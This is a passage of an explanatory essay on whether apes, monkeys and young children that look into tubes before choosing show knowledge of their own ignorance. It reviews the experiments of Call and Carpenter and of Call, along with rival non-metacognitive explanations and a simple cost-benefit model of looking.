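# Information-seeking before choice as evidence of knowing one's ignorance

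## The tube task and its first results

Information-seeking before choice means gathering information before making a decision. Psychologists study it in animals and people as possible evidence of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own mental states, such as memory or knowledge, and using the result to guide behavior. A creature that looks for a fact only when it lacks that fact seems to know that it lacks it. In the best-known test, the tube task, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, and the subject may bend down and look inside them before choosing one. On seen trials the subject watches the food go in, and on unseen trials a screen blocks its view. Many apes and young children look more often on unseen trials than on seen ones, a pattern called selective looking. Researchers disagree about whether this shows that the subjects know their own ignorance, and the same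 question now arises for language models that can search the web before they answer.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, credit the psychologist John Flavell with the word metacognition and report that its boundaries are still disputed. Declarative metacognition requires concepts, because the thinker represents its own beliefs as beliefs, in something like language. Procedural metacognition requires only feelings, such as uncertainty, that guide behaviour without any thought such as "I do not know". Much of the debate about animals is over whether they have the procedural kind and whether it should be called "meta" at all.

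In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) give monitoring and control, the two halves of the definition, a more exact meaning. They split thinking into two levels. The object-level stores and recalls things, and the meta-level holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level. Control is the flow back down, which can start an action, keep it going or stop it. In the tube task, the memory of where the food went would belong to the object-level, registering that there is no such memory would be monitoring, and bending down to look would be control. Nelson and Narens studied monitoring mainly through people's reports about their own minds. Apes cannot give such reports, so researchers can see only the bending and must always infer the monitoring.

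An information-seeking task is any test in which the subject may gather information before making a final choice. It differs from tests in which an animal merely declines a hard trial, as a dolphin did when tones were too close to a target pitch to tell apart (Hampton, 2009, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*). According to *The Information-Seeking Paradigm* (Marsh, 2019), information-seeking tasks have a practical advantage. Apes look for food anyway, so they need little training and have little chance to learn which cue goes with which rewarded response.

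The idea had a forerunner. According to Subias and colleagues, Premack and Woodruff let a chimpanzee named Sarah peek into one of two opaque containers before choosing between them, and she tended to peek when she was uncertain which held the better reward. But the controlled version, with trials that differ only in what the subject has been able to see, starts with Call and Carpenter (2001), in *Do apes and children know what they have seen?*

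### The procedure

There was already good evidence that chimpanzees keep track of what other chimpanzees have and have not seen. But when Call and Carpenter began their work, they knew of no study that had tested whether apes know what they themselves have seen.

The first subjects were three chimpanzees and three orangutans at the Yerkes primate centre in the United States. The tubes were 30 cm long and made of opaque white plastic. Some were open right through, so an ape looking in at the near end could see any food inside. Others were closed by a piece of cardboard that hid the food behind it.

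In a trial, the experimenter set two tubes on a low platform just beyond the ape's reach, with their ends pointing at the cage. He showed the ape a piece of orange and put it in one of the tubes. Then he pushed the platform against the fence, and the ape chose by touching a tube. It had one choice, and got the orange only if it touched the right tube.

On unseen trials the experimenter first put a cardboard screen between the ape and the tubes. He also put his hand into both tubes, so that neither noise nor his movements could reveal where the food was. On half of all trials he pushed the platform forward at once, and on the other half he waited five seconds, watching the ape with a neutral expression. The delay was meant to keep apes from grabbing at the food before they thought of looking. Each ape had 128 trials, 96 of them unseen. The unseen trials were split equally between two open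 tubes, two closed tubes, and one of each.

Because the platform was low, an ape had to bend its head or body to see into a tube, which made looks easy to count. A second observer, who scored a fifth of the sessions, agreed closely with the first. No one taught the apes to look, but they had up to five minutes with the tubes beforehand, when they looked through them, touched them and poked at the cardboard. Roberts, McMillan and colleagues, in *Information Seeking in Animals*, doubt that a habit of looking carried over from those few minutes, since the apes went straight to looking once the test began and did not go back to poking.

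### Looking and finding

Call and Carpenter ran the task three times, changing it slightly each time. The figures below are percentages of trials, except those in the first and last rows.

| | Apes, two tubes | Chimpanzees, three tubes | Children, three tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| Correct by guessing | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Correct on seen trials | 100 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Correct on unseen trials, no delay | 66.7 | (always a delay) | 68.3 |
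| Correct on unseen trials, 5-second delay | 80.6 | 56.0 | 76.4 |
| Correct on unseen trials when the subject looked | 82.9 | 81.6 | 97.3 |
| Correct on unseen trials when it did not look | 45.1 | 45.8 | 30.2 |
| Subjects that never looked | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In the first experiment, the apes looked more on unseen trials than on seen ones, and more when they had to wait. Five of the six looked on the first unseen trial, and the sixth on the third. Call and Carpenter analyzed the seen/unseen difference with one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. On the stricter two-tailed test, the result for these six animals would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the difference does pass that test in the next two experiments.

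Looking clearly helped the apes find the food. On unseen trials, they found it 82.9% of the time when they looked and 45.1% of the time when they didn't, and the lower figure is about what guessing would give. On a third of the unseen trials both tubes were closed, so looking could reveal nothing and the ape had to guess. An ape that looked on every unseen trial and drew every possible conclusion would therefore have been right about 83% of the time. If the apes' looks were spread evenly over the kinds of tube, their 82.9% was close to the best possible score.

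For the second experiment, Call and Carpenter dropped the closed tubes, added a third open one and always imposed the delay. They tested eleven chimpanzees, three of them from the first experiment, on 16 seen and 32 unseen trials each. The group again looked more on unseen trials, but fewer than half of the chimpanzees did so steadily. Three never looked into a tube. Of the eight that did, four looked on the first unseen trial, and the others started on the second, sixth, seventeenth and twenty-fifth. Five of the eight then kept looking regularly, two looked regularly for a while and stopped, and one looked only now and then. Only five of the eleven chimpanzees did better than guessing when they had not seen the food go in.

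The chimpanzees that never looked are hard to interpret. They may not have known that they were ignorant. They may equally have known but not realized that looking would help, or not wanted the banana enough to bend down and look. The chimpanzees that started looking late are more informative. Their looking appeared suddenly, without the gradual increase that trial-and-error learning usually produces. Call and Carpenter note that either insight or rapid associative learning would explain this, and they do not claim to be able to tell which it was.

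Looking also helped these chimpanzees less than it could have. Every tube was open, so a chimpanzee that looked could always have found the food, but they missed it on nearly one trial in five. One chimpanzee, Rita, usually chose the tube she had just seen was empty.

The children in the third experiment were 27 to 32 months old, well below the age of about four at which children reliably answer spoken questions about how they know something. They came from day-care centres in the Atlanta area and played for stickers and small toys. In the warm-up, the experimenter used upturned bowls that the children could not look under, so the practice taught them only to touch the container they wanted. Each child then had 18 trials in one session: six seen, six unseen with no delay, and six unseen with the five-second delay.

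Ten of the twelve children looked before choosing, seven of them on the first unseen trial. They chose correctly 97.3% of the time after looking, but were guessing when they did not look (30.2% correct). The statistical comparison of these figures includes only six children, presumably those who looked on some trials but not others. The delay had little effect on how often the children looked, though it had clearly affected the apes. Call and Carpenter's explanation is that apes have trouble restraining themselves when food is in reach, and a forced wait gives them the chance to look.

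### Search patterns and choice by exclusion

An animal with a fixed routine of checking every tube would look on unseen trials without keeping track of what it had found, so how a subject searches may be as informative as whether it searches. Call and Carpenter therefore sorted searches on unseen trials into three kinds. In an efficient search, the subject stops as soon as more looking cannot help, which is when it has seen the food, one empty and one closed tube, or two closed tubes. An excessive search continues past that point. An insufficient search ends before the subject has seen the food or could have worked out where it is.

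*Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* (2025) makes the demand more general, requiring that subjects search only when information is missing and that their search suit the particular information that is missing.

By this measure, about half of the apes' searches in the first experiment were efficient, but some individuals searched the same way regardless of what they found. Chantek, an orangutan, always stopped after one look, while Travis, a chimpanzee, and Solok, another orangutan, kept looking. In the second experiment, excessive searches were about as common as efficient ones, and chimpanzees that saw the food on their first look still looked into another tube half the time. The children, by contrast, almost always stopped when they saw the sticker, and most of their excessive searches involved checking the third tube after finding the first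 two empty.

Call and Carpenter think an unnecessary look counts little, if at all, against self-knowledge, since looking took these subjects almost no effort and people also recheck for a passport they know they have packed. *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools* (Perdue, Evans and Beran, 2018) gives this view some support. Perdue and colleagues hid food in one of five lidded containers and gave three chimpanzees a piece of pipe that they could use to lift the lids before choosing. When the chimpanzees got the pipe on every trial, they often used it to lift the lid of a container whose food they had just seen. The chimpanzees then had to give up the chance to choose immediately in order to get the pipe. With practice, all three came to take it more often when they had seen only an empty container than when they had seen the food. This suggests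 that the over-checking depended at least partly on how little they had to give up to check.

The most interesting trials are those in which a subject found the food without seeing it first. In choice by exclusion, an ape looks into one tube, finds it empty, and takes the other without looking inside. In the first experiment, the apes did this on 26.8% of the trials in which the first tube they looked into was empty, and five of the six did it at least once. With three tubes, the subject has to rule out two, and the rate fell to 13.9% of the relevant trials, with only two chimpanzees choosing this way. The children's rate was 4.6%, also from two individuals.

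These numbers are small, but Marsh explains why they matter. An animal that was only foraging, or that only wanted the pleasure of seeing food, should keep looking until it sees food, and here the search ends before that. A simpler explanation is possible, at least for two tubes. An ape that tends to stop after one look, and that avoids a tube it has just seen to be empty, will choose the right tube without inferring anything about it. Chantek always stopped after one look, which fits this explanation rather well. The explanation is harder to sustain when an ape finds two of three tubes empty, because the ape has to avoid both and also forgo a third look that carries no penalty, but only two chimpanzees ever did this.

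Later studies suggest that choice by exclusion is uncommon. In experiments by Perdue and colleagues, only one of the three chimpanzees inferred where the food must be and chose without searching. Subias and colleagues conclude that apes rarely do this, especially as the number of hiding places grows. They suggest either that the reasoning is too demanding or that animals may not be able to monitor what they have inferred in the way they monitor what they have seen.

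### What the difference between seen and unseen trials establishes

The tube task meets Hampton's four requirements for a behavioural test of metacognition. It has a primary behaviour that an observer can score as right or wrong (choosing a tube), and success varies, from near perfect on seen trials to much worse on unseen ones. It also has a secondary behaviour from which one might infer monitoring (looking). The two behaviours are related, because subjects look more often when an uninformed choice would be a guess. The test is stronger because the experimenter decides what the subject knows and does not have to estimate it afterwards.

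The contrast shows that whether many apes and most of these young children look depends on whether they have had access to the information they need. This looking often appears at the first opportunity, and it gets them more food or stickers. As Roberts and colleagues say, the whole metacognitive claim comes from the difference between the two kinds of trial, since looking into tubes by itself is just exploring.

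The contrast does not show what produces the difference. Hampton says that a test can meet all four conditions and still leave the mechanism open. He distinguishes private mechanisms, which rely on access that only the subject has to its own mind, from public ones, which rely on things anyone present could observe. The screen is a public cue, because a bystander could tell as well as the ape whether it had seen the food go in. Subias and colleagues raise a related worry using the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. An ape on an unseen trial is certainly ignorant of where the food is, but that ignorance might change its behaviour directly, without the ape knowing that it is ignorant. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022) first describes the apes as knowing when they did not know, then concedes that a simple search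 strategy would produce the same behaviour.

Call and Carpenter raised two alternatives to their preferred reading. One is that the subjects had learned associations, during the experiment or earlier in life, that governed when they looked and when they chose straight away. Call and Carpenter answer that choice by exclusion would be a very awkward association to learn, because the cue is compound (this tube and that tube are both empty) and the subject must reach somewhere other than where the cue appeared. This is a fair point about exclusion, but exclusion was rare. The ordinary finding requires only a much simpler association between not having seen food and looking for it. Because the apes looked on the first unseen trial, they are unlikely to have learned this association in the experiment, but adult apes could have learned it years earlier while finding food.

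The other alternative, which concedes more, is that the subjects knew what they had seen but not what they knew. An ape could register that it had not seen the orange go in, and look for that reason, without understanding that seeing produces knowledge. Call and Carpenter regard seeing as a much less demanding mental state to understand than knowing. Such an ape would still be keeping track of a fact about itself, so this alternative allows some metacognition, but only about what the ape has seen. Call and Carpenter again cite exclusion in reply, because an ape that picks a tube it has never looked into is using more than a record of what it has seen.

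If that answer is right, species might differ in whether they can monitor what they have seen, what they have inferred, or both, and Marsh finds a hint of this in later work. Every species tested so far can locate food by exclusion when it has no chance to look. When they could look, the monkeys did so anyway, while some of the great apes relied on the inference and left the last container unchecked, though individual apes varied widely. Marsh raises the possibility that monkeys know what they have seen, while apes also know what they have inferred.

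## The case that looking shows knowledge of one's own ignorance

An animal could look selectively by following one simple rule, but an animal that checks its own information should also look more when that information is old or a mistake would have worse consequences, and less when looking takes more effort or it has already got the answer in another way. Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong?*, tested these four predictions in three experiments with 26 gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo, 14 of which took part in all three. The results mostly matched his predictions, and they remain central to the case that looking is metacognitive.

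### The passport effect

In earlier tube studies, apes looked on about 35% of trials in which they had seen where the food was hidden. These looks seem to count against metacognition, because an ape that knows where the food is, and knows that it knows, has no need to look. Forgetting probably doesn't explain them, since the delays were very short and apes rarely lose track of food over a few seconds.

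Call's explanation is the passport effect, in which someone checks something they already know because a mistake would have serious consequences. He draws the example from his own travel habits. He packs his passport and plane ticket the night before a flight, and in the morning he checks that they are still in the bag. Nobody has touched the bag and he remembers where he put them, but he knows that he could be wrong. He doesn't check again thirty seconds later, and he is less likely to check before a train journey because a train ticket is easier to replace.

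If apes double-check what they already know, as travellers do with their passports, then their looks on seen trials may be evidence for metacognition after all. But this risks making the view too easy to defend. If looking on unseen trials shows that an ape knows it is ignorant, and looking on seen trials shows that it is being careful, then almost any pattern of looking would fit. The passport effect is a useful explanation only if the unneeded looks vary as a traveller's checks do, with the age of the memory, how serious a mistake would be and how much effort checking takes.

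Call (2013), in *Seeking information in non-human animals*, gives the strongest version of this view, describing apes' searches as targeted, integrated and facultative. Apes don't search at random, and they combine several kinds of information, including what they have inferred. They also search more or less depending on what they already know, how much effort searching takes and what they would lose by choosing wrongly. Call concludes that great apes have some access to the causes of their uncertainty, which is a stronger claim than saying that they feel uncertain. An ape that only felt uneasy might do anything to relieve the feeling, whereas an ape with access to the cause would know that it didn't know where the food was and that it could find out by looking.

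### Sound and effort

In the first experiment, seven chimpanzees, five gorillas and four bonobos chose between two tubes, one of which held a monkey biscuit. Plastic covers stopped them from looking in until the experimenter was ready to push the platform forward. Besides ordinary seen and unseen trials, there were shaken trials, in which the experimenter hid the biscuit in one of the tubes behind a screen, removed the screen, and shook each tube in turn with his hands over the ends. The biscuit rattled, so an ape could hear which tube it was in, but the ape could still look before choosing.

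Call ran each kind of trial with two arrangements of the tubes. An ape only had to bend down to see inside when the tubes were straight, but had to bend down and sideways and strain its eyes when they were at a 60-degree angle. Each ape had 12 trials of each kind with each arrangement. The table gives the median percentage of trials on which the apes of each species looked.

| | Seen | Shaken | Unseen |
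|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight tubes** | | | |
| Gorillas | 0 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Chimpanzees | 58.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Bonobos | 62.5 | 91.7 | 100 |
| **Angled tubes** | | | |
| Gorillas | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Chimpanzees | 25 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Bonobos | 25 | 66.7 | 100 |

As a group, the 16 apes showed no reliable difference in how often they looked on shaken and unseen trials. But only seven of them had passed an earlier test in which they had to find food in one of two cups by the noise it made. When Call pooled the two arrangements and analyzed these seven separately, they looked less often after hearing the rattle. The test statistic implies that six of the seven changed in this direction. The apes that had failed the earlier test looked equally often with and without the rattle.

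The predicted effect appeared in fewer than half of the apes, but I don't think this weakens the argument, because a rattle is only information to an animal that can use it. An ape that cannot tell what the noise means is still ignorant and ought to look. The nine apes that failed the earlier test also serve as a control. They saw the same shaking and waited just as long, so neither the handling of the tubes nor the extra time can explain why the other seven looked less.

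The finding counts against any account in which only the sight of food ends a search. It is weaker evidence that apes monitor their own knowledge, because an ape that can use the rattle has a good idea of where the biscuit is, and that alone might make it reach without looking. The evidence also comes from only seven animals, three of them gorillas, which seldom looked in any condition.

Making it harder to look had a clearer effect. Call reports that the angled tubes reduced looking by 41% on seen trials but only 12% on unseen trials. He doesn't say whether these are percentage points or proportions of the starting rate, though proportions fit the table better. The gorillas' median on seen trials was already zero, and the medians of the other two species fell by 33 and 37.5 points, so an average fall of 41 points across all 16 apes is unlikely. Either way, the chimpanzees and bonobos mostly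 gave up unnecessary looks and kept the necessary ones. Call takes this to mean that they knew when they could skip a look without losing much.

There are two reasons for caution. Call tested each fall separately and found both significant, but he reports no test of whether one was larger than the other. He also ran the two arrangements one after the other, apparently in the same order for every ape, so some apes may have learned with practice that looking on seen trials gained them nothing. Later work makes this second concern less serious. In their review, Subias and colleagues cite Call's study and a study of gorillas, and report that apes facing more effort make fewer unnecessary looks but still look often when they need to.

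A deeper problem is that apes would show the same pattern if they had a strong motive to look on unseen trials and a weak one on seen trials. Making looking more effortful would deter them on seen trials first, whatever the source of the weak motive.

Call thinks it would be premature to conclude that gorillas are less metacognitive than other apes because they looked less often, though he mentions that they are also less likely to recognize themselves in mirrors. The gorillas still looked least on seen trials, and his other two experiments found no significant differences between species. Subias and colleagues suggest that gorillas may be more sensitive to physical effort, or more confident.

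### Old memories

Call next tested whether apes look more as their memories fade. He took the idea from work on rhesus monkeys, in which two monkeys remembered a picture less well after longer delays and one of them declined more memory tests. He let 24 apes watch food go into one of two tubes and then made them wait 5, 20, 60 or 120 seconds before choosing.

Forgetting is hard to measure in the tube task because an ape that looks will usually choose correctly whether it remembered or not. Call therefore used two kinds of trial. On blocked trials, wooden blocks stayed in front of the tubes, so the ape had to choose from memory and its mistakes showed how much it had forgotten. On unblocked trials, the experimenter removed the blocks before pushing the platform forward, and Call counted how often the ape looked. Each ape had six trials of each kind at each delay.

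As the delay grew, the apes made more mistakes on blocked trials and looked more on unblocked ones. The correlation between accuracy and looking was -0.99, but it was calculated from only four points, one average for each delay. Any two things that change steadily with time will correlate strongly across four averages. We can't tell from this correlation whether the apes that forgot most were the ones that looked most, or whether a given ape looked when its own memory had failed.

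The evidence that the apes forgot is also weaker than the evidence that they looked more. The fall in accuracy is significant only because Call used one-tailed tests throughout; a two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The rise in looking is significant on either test. This difference need not weaken his case, since people often become less sure of a memory before they start getting it wrong, and apes might too.

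Forgetting may not be the only reason apes looked more after a wait. In the original tube task, a five-second wait made them look more even on unseen trials, when they had no memory of the food's location to lose, perhaps because waiting helped them resist grabbing. A two-minute wait might help more. Call's delay experiment had no unseen trials, so its results don't show whether the apes looked more because their memory had faded or because their urge to grab had weakened.

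A different problem is that the apes often remembered the location they were checking. They usually looked first into the tube with the food, even after two minutes. They did so less reliably as the delay grew, but still well above chance. If an ape looked because it had forgotten where the food was, it should have been as likely to look first into the empty tube.

Call accepts that forgetting cannot be the whole explanation. He proposes that apes sometimes looked because they lacked information and sometimes to make sure they were right. He therefore claims that apes know they could be wrong, which is different from knowing that they have forgotten. This reading is reasonable, but a weak memory might produce the same behaviour without any such knowledge. The memory could be strong enough to steer the first look towards the right tube but too weak to make the ape reach for it straight away.

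### Better food

The best test of the passport effect would change how much the ape loses by making a mistake while keeping its information the same. Call tried to do this with 21 apes by varying the food. The better reward was a grape, and the worse one was a piece of orange or carrot. When the apes could choose between them openly, they picked the grape on a median of 87.5% of trials. Each ape then had 24 seen and 24 unseen trials, half with each kind of food. The experimenter always showed the ape the food first, so it knew what it could win even on unseen trials.

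The apes looked more often when the food was a grape, on both seen and unseen trials. The seen trials matter most, because if apes looked only when they did not know where the food was, the kind of food should have made no difference once they had watched it go in. If they looked only when the urge to reach was weak, they should have looked less for grapes, which presumably make an ape keener to reach. Their behaviour resembles that of a traveller who checks carefully for a passport because there is more to lose.

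This reasoning assumes that the apes remembered the grape's location as well as the carrot's, and Call checked this in two ways. On seen trials, the apes' first looks went to the correct tube about equally often for both foods. He also hid each food under one of two opaque cups, where the apes couldn't look before choosing, and they almost always chose correctly with both foods. But the cup test is easy, so near-perfect scores could hide small differences in memory. Even so, forgetting could explain the result only if apes remembered better food less well, which would be odd.

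A more plausible objection is that apes look because they enjoy seeing grapes. Call replies that if this were their only reason, they should have looked equally often on seen and unseen trials, but they looked more on unseen ones. He adds that enjoyment cannot explain the effects of delay or of the rattle. These are good replies to the idea that enjoyment explains all looking, but it could still explain some. Apes might look on unseen trials because they don't know where the food is, and take some extra looks on both kinds of trial because they enjoy seeing grapes. Subias and colleagues caution in their review that the unnecessary looks could arise in this way.

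Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)*, tested this possibility directly in nine free-ranging monkeys. They placed food in a single tube and made the monkey wait ten seconds before it could take it. With only one tube the monkeys could not choose wrongly, but they still looked on 25% of trials with sweet potato or carrot and 53% with a peanut. Better food can therefore increase looking when a mistake is impossible, at least in macaques. However, the monkeys that looked most into the single tube were not the ones that had looked most on seen trials of the ordinary task. With the less attractive food, monkeys that looked more into the single tube tended to have looked less on seen trials. Subias and colleagues conclude that both the passport effect and a failure to resist looking remain possible.

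Marsh cites work with only three orangutans, which looked more when a mistake was more likely or had worse consequences. Varying the risk of a mistake tests the passport effect more directly than varying the quality of the food, because raising the chance of a wrong choice does not make the food any nicer to look at.

### The argument from flexible looking

Call argues that one idea, that apes know they could be wrong, explains all of these results, while each simpler account explains only some. Generalized search, the hypothesis that an animal with no location to act on explores until it sees food, does not easily explain why apes that heard the rattle chose without looking, or how apes chose by exclusion. Response competition, the hypothesis that looking appears whenever the urge to reach is too weak to suppress it, predicts the opposite of the food-quality result. Learned responses to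 particular arrangements of tubes do not easily explain how apes adjusted to new conditions without training. According to Marsh, Call refers to such accounts as "narrow beam" explanations.

The argument is good against any single narrow account but weaker against a combination of them, and a critic need not explain every look in the same way. Several of the effects are also modest or come from few animals, so Call's case depends more on the breadth of the pattern than on the strength of any one result.

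Call finds anxiety the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. An ape might feel anxious when its memory is poor or when it could win a prized food such as a grape, and look into the tubes to relieve the feeling. This would explain the effects of both delay and food quality. Call objects that it would not explain the effect of effort, because an ape should be just as anxious whether the tubes are straight or angled. This objection is not very strong, because a hungry animal works less for food when the work gets harder, without being any less hungry. An anxious ape could likewise put up with its anxiety when looking took more effort.

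Call also replies that an ape must somehow assess the state of its own information to be anxious at the right moments, and that this assessment might itself be metacognitive. He adds that the apes on seen trials can't have been very uncertain, because they were very accurate even without looking and looked much less often when looking became harder. He infers that uncertainty alone does not explain their checking and that they must also have considered that they could be wrong. But a small uncertainty can matter when there is more to lose, and an animal could weigh the likely gain from a look against the effort of looking without thinking about its own mind.

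Call leaves open whether the apes represent their own beliefs as beliefs, so his claim that they know they could be wrong is compatible with purely procedural metacognition.

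## Explanations of looking that need no self-knowledge

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed five main explanations of looking that don't require an ape to know anything about its own mind. All five predict more looking on unseen trials than on seen ones, so the basic result of the tube task doesn't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when the ape has to wait, when looking takes more effort and when the food is better. The table lists each explanation's simplest predictions, and the last row shows what Call's apes did.

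| | Seen | Unseen | After a delay | Harder to look | Better food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized search | No looks | Looks until it sees food | More, once it has forgotten the place | Fewer on unseen trials | No change on seen trials |
| Response competition | Few looks | Many looks | More, as the urge to reach fades | Fewer, mostly on seen trials | Fewer on seen trials |
| Learned cues | No looks | Many looks | No change | Fewer on unseen trials | No change |
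| Anxiety | Few looks | Many looks | More | Fewer, if the anxiety is mild | More |
| First-order uncertainty | Few looks | Many looks | More | Fewer, mostly when the ape is fairly sure | More |
| What the apes did | Some looks | Many looks | More | Fewer, mostly on seen trials | More on both |

### Searching, reaching and learned cues

Generalized search is the simplest of the five explanations. An animal with no location to act on explores until it sees food. Any foraging animal needs a routine like this, and an ape could apply it to unfamiliar tubes on the first trial. *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes* reports that apes also look for hidden tools, but notes that finding a tool could be a step toward getting food.

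The routine could plausibly explain why some apes stopped looking after finding an empty tube or hearing a rattle, since inference and sound also give an animal a location to act on. But as Marsh points out, it doesn't explain why apes sometimes look when they have just watched the food go in. In these seen trials, the apes already had a location and still looked more for a grape than for a piece of carrot.

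The response competition account starts from the fact that an ape cannot reach for a tube and bend down to look into it at the same time. On this account, watching food go into a tube creates a strong urge to reach for that tube, which prevents looking. When the ape has not seen where the food went (unseen trials), no tube is more attractive than the others, so the urge is weak and the ape does something else, such as looking. The account fits the effect of the five-second wait on unseen trials, which the metacognitive account alone does not predict.

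Response competition can also explain why apes look more after longer delays. Marsh lists this result among those that the rival accounts can't explain, though she grants that response competition fits many of the patterns. A model that the psychologists Jonathon Crystal and Allison Foote applied to memory tests suggests how it could fit the delay result too. As Roberts and colleagues describe the model, an animal's tendency to take the test is strong at first and weakens as its memory of a picture fades. Its tendency to decline is low but steady, because declining sometimes earns food. The animal declines once the first tendency becomes weaker than the second. If looking takes the place of declining, the model predicts that apes will look more after longer waits.

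The food-quality result remains a problem for the idea that reaching competes with looking. If a grape strengthens the urge to look as well as the urge to reach, as a supporter could argue, the idea no longer predicts which the animal will do. Perdue and colleagues add that their chimpanzees had earlier sought information selectively when they had to name a hidden food, a task in which reaching could not compete with looking.

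The third explanation is that apes have learned when to look, because looking around a screen or a person's back has often led them to something good. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* rules out learning during the test by giving each of 120 monkeys a single decision, but the learning could still have happened earlier in life, which is the more plausible version of the explanation.

The bigger problem is that the rule "a screen means look" explains only the difference between seen and unseen trials. Call used no screen in the seen trials where he varied the delay or the food. Explaining those results would require further learned rules about long waits and good food. Apes may well have such rules, but an account that adds a rule for each new result predicts very little.

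### Anxiety and uncertainty about the food

The anxiety explanation fits nearly all of Call's results, but it doesn't explain what in the ape raises the anxiety on the right trials. Call replied that whatever does so might itself be metacognitive.

First-order uncertainty offers a way to answer him. A first-order explanation appeals only to the animal's states about the world. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, give the example of an animal comparing two lines. The thought that the left-hand line is longer is first-order, while the thought that one is uncertain whether it is longer is higher-order, because it is about a state of mind. In the tube task, an ape might only weakly expect food in the left tube. That expectation is about the tube, and its weakness could make the ape anxious or make it look, without the ape thinking about the expectation.

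Carruthers and Williams use this idea mainly to explain why monkeys decline difficult tests. They propose that the monkeys imagine the likely results of each option and avoid those that seem risky. Capuchin monkeys made little use of the option to decline when there were two possible answers and a guess earned food half the time, but they began to use it well when there were six possible answers and a guess would succeed less than 20% of the time. An animal that weighs risks should change in this way, and the change seems hard to explain if capuchins lack access to their own uncertainty.

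### When a look is worth its cost

A small calculation shows how much of the apes' behaviour a first-order account can reproduce. Suppose that an ape would choose correctly now with probability *p*, that the food is worth *V* to it, and that a look costs *c* and always reveals the food. If it chooses at once, it can expect *pV* on average. If it looks first, it gets *V* − *c*. Looking is better when *V* − *c* is greater than *pV*, which means when

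(1 − *p*) × *V* > *c*.

The left side is the average loss from choosing without looking. The table lists this loss and the better action for three levels of information.

| | Unseen (*p* = 0.5) | Seen, then a delay (*p* = 0.8) | Just seen (*p* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V* = 10, *c* = 1 | 5, look | 2, look | 0.5, choose |
| *V* = 30, *c* = 1 | 15, look | 6, look | 1.5, look |
| *V* = 10, *c* = 3 | 5, look | 2, choose | 0.5, choose |

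The first row shows selective looking and the effect of delay. In the second row, the food is worth three times as much, so checking is worthwhile even when the ape has just watched someone fill the tube, which is the passport effect. In the third row, looking takes more effort, and the ape no longer looks after a delay but still looks when it most needs to. The ape should look whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*/*V*, which is 0.9 in the first row, about 0.97 in the second and 0.7 in the third.

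Apes look on some seen trials and not on others. The rule gives only one answer for each value of *p*, but it can still produce this pattern because *p* presumably varies from trial to trial with how closely the ape watches. If *p* is usually between 0.85 and 1 on seen trials, a threshold of 0.9 will produce occasional looks and a threshold of 0.7 almost none, while looking on unseen trials will hardly change. Call found roughly this pattern when he angled the tubes.

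The rule also covers several results that the simpler accounts could not easily explain. A rattle raises *p*, but only for an ape that can interpret it. Finding one of two tubes empty raises *p* from 0.5 to nearly 1, if the ape draws the inference, so a second look gains almost nothing. With three tubes, finding one empty leaves *p* at 0.5, so another look is worthwhile. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which three orangutans chose among two, three or four containers without having seen where the food went. The orangutans looked more often when there were more containers, and the average loss from guessing also rises with the number of containers, from 5 to 6.7 to 7.5 when *V* is 10.

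Some looks don't fit this account. Chimpanzees that had just seen the food often looked into another tube, and macaques looked into a tube even when it was the only one they could choose. In both cases *p* is about 1, so even a look that takes very little effort is wasted. Habit or enjoyment of the sight of food would have to explain these looks.

There is also evidence that chimpanzees use something like *p* when they have no chance to look. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups, then offered to swap it for a smaller but certain reward. They accepted more often when they had not seen where the food went. If the hidden food is worth 10 and the certain reward 7, an animal should accept at *p* = 0.5, where its cup is worth 5 on average, and refuse at *p* = 0.95, where its cup is worth 9.5.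 Jones and Call found the same effect when they hid the food out of sight on every trial and varied only the number of hiding places, so the chimpanzees were not just responding to a blocked view.

An ape that uses *p* may not know its own state, because *p* can describe two things. It can be the probability that the food is in the left tube, which is a fact about the tube, or the probability that the ape will be right if it picks the left tube, which is a fact about the ape. In this task the two probabilities are equal, so the rule produces the same behaviour whichever one the ape uses.

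A defender of metacognition could object that the food is either in the tube or not, so an 80% chance of food reflects only the ape's uncertainty, and an ape that responds to *p* is responding to the state of its own information. This is true, but an expectation can depend on an animal's information without being about that information. Someone who takes an umbrella because the sky looks grey is also relying on incomplete information, but may be thinking only about rain.

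Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, say that metacognition lets an animal balance the need for information against the cost of getting it and the risk of going without. The rule uses almost exactly these quantities, so an animal may balance them without representing its own mind, unless finding *p* requires it to.

### Carruthers on curiosity

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has criticized metacognitive readings of animal experiments since 2008. He accepts that monkeys and apes make flexible decisions, but he objects to inferring metacognition from flexible control. With the psychologist David Williams, he points out that research on humans defines metacognition as thinking *about* one's own thinking, so it is not enough for one process to control another. Attention, for example, controls perception but is not considered metacognitive.

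Carruthers and Williams allow that a metacognitive state might be much simpler than a thought in words. An animal might sense its own uncertainty in roughly the way it sees a colour. Or it might think about a mental state without recognizing it as one, as a walker can think "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape without recognizing that it is a bear. But a metacognitive state would still have to represent something in the animal's own mind, and they argue that looking requires no such state.

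Their alternative is that curiosity, and the similar motive behind a search for food, is an emotion-like attitude whose content is a question. Suppose a hungry monkey knows that food is in one of two places but not which. It fails to call up a location, and this failure triggers a state with the content *where the food is*. The state motivates the monkey to approach and look, and normally lasts until the monkey forms a belief that answers the question, such as *the food is in B*. The monkey's ignorance causes the state but isn't part of what the state is about. Similarly, a lack of water makes an animal thirsty without the animal having any thought about the water in its body.

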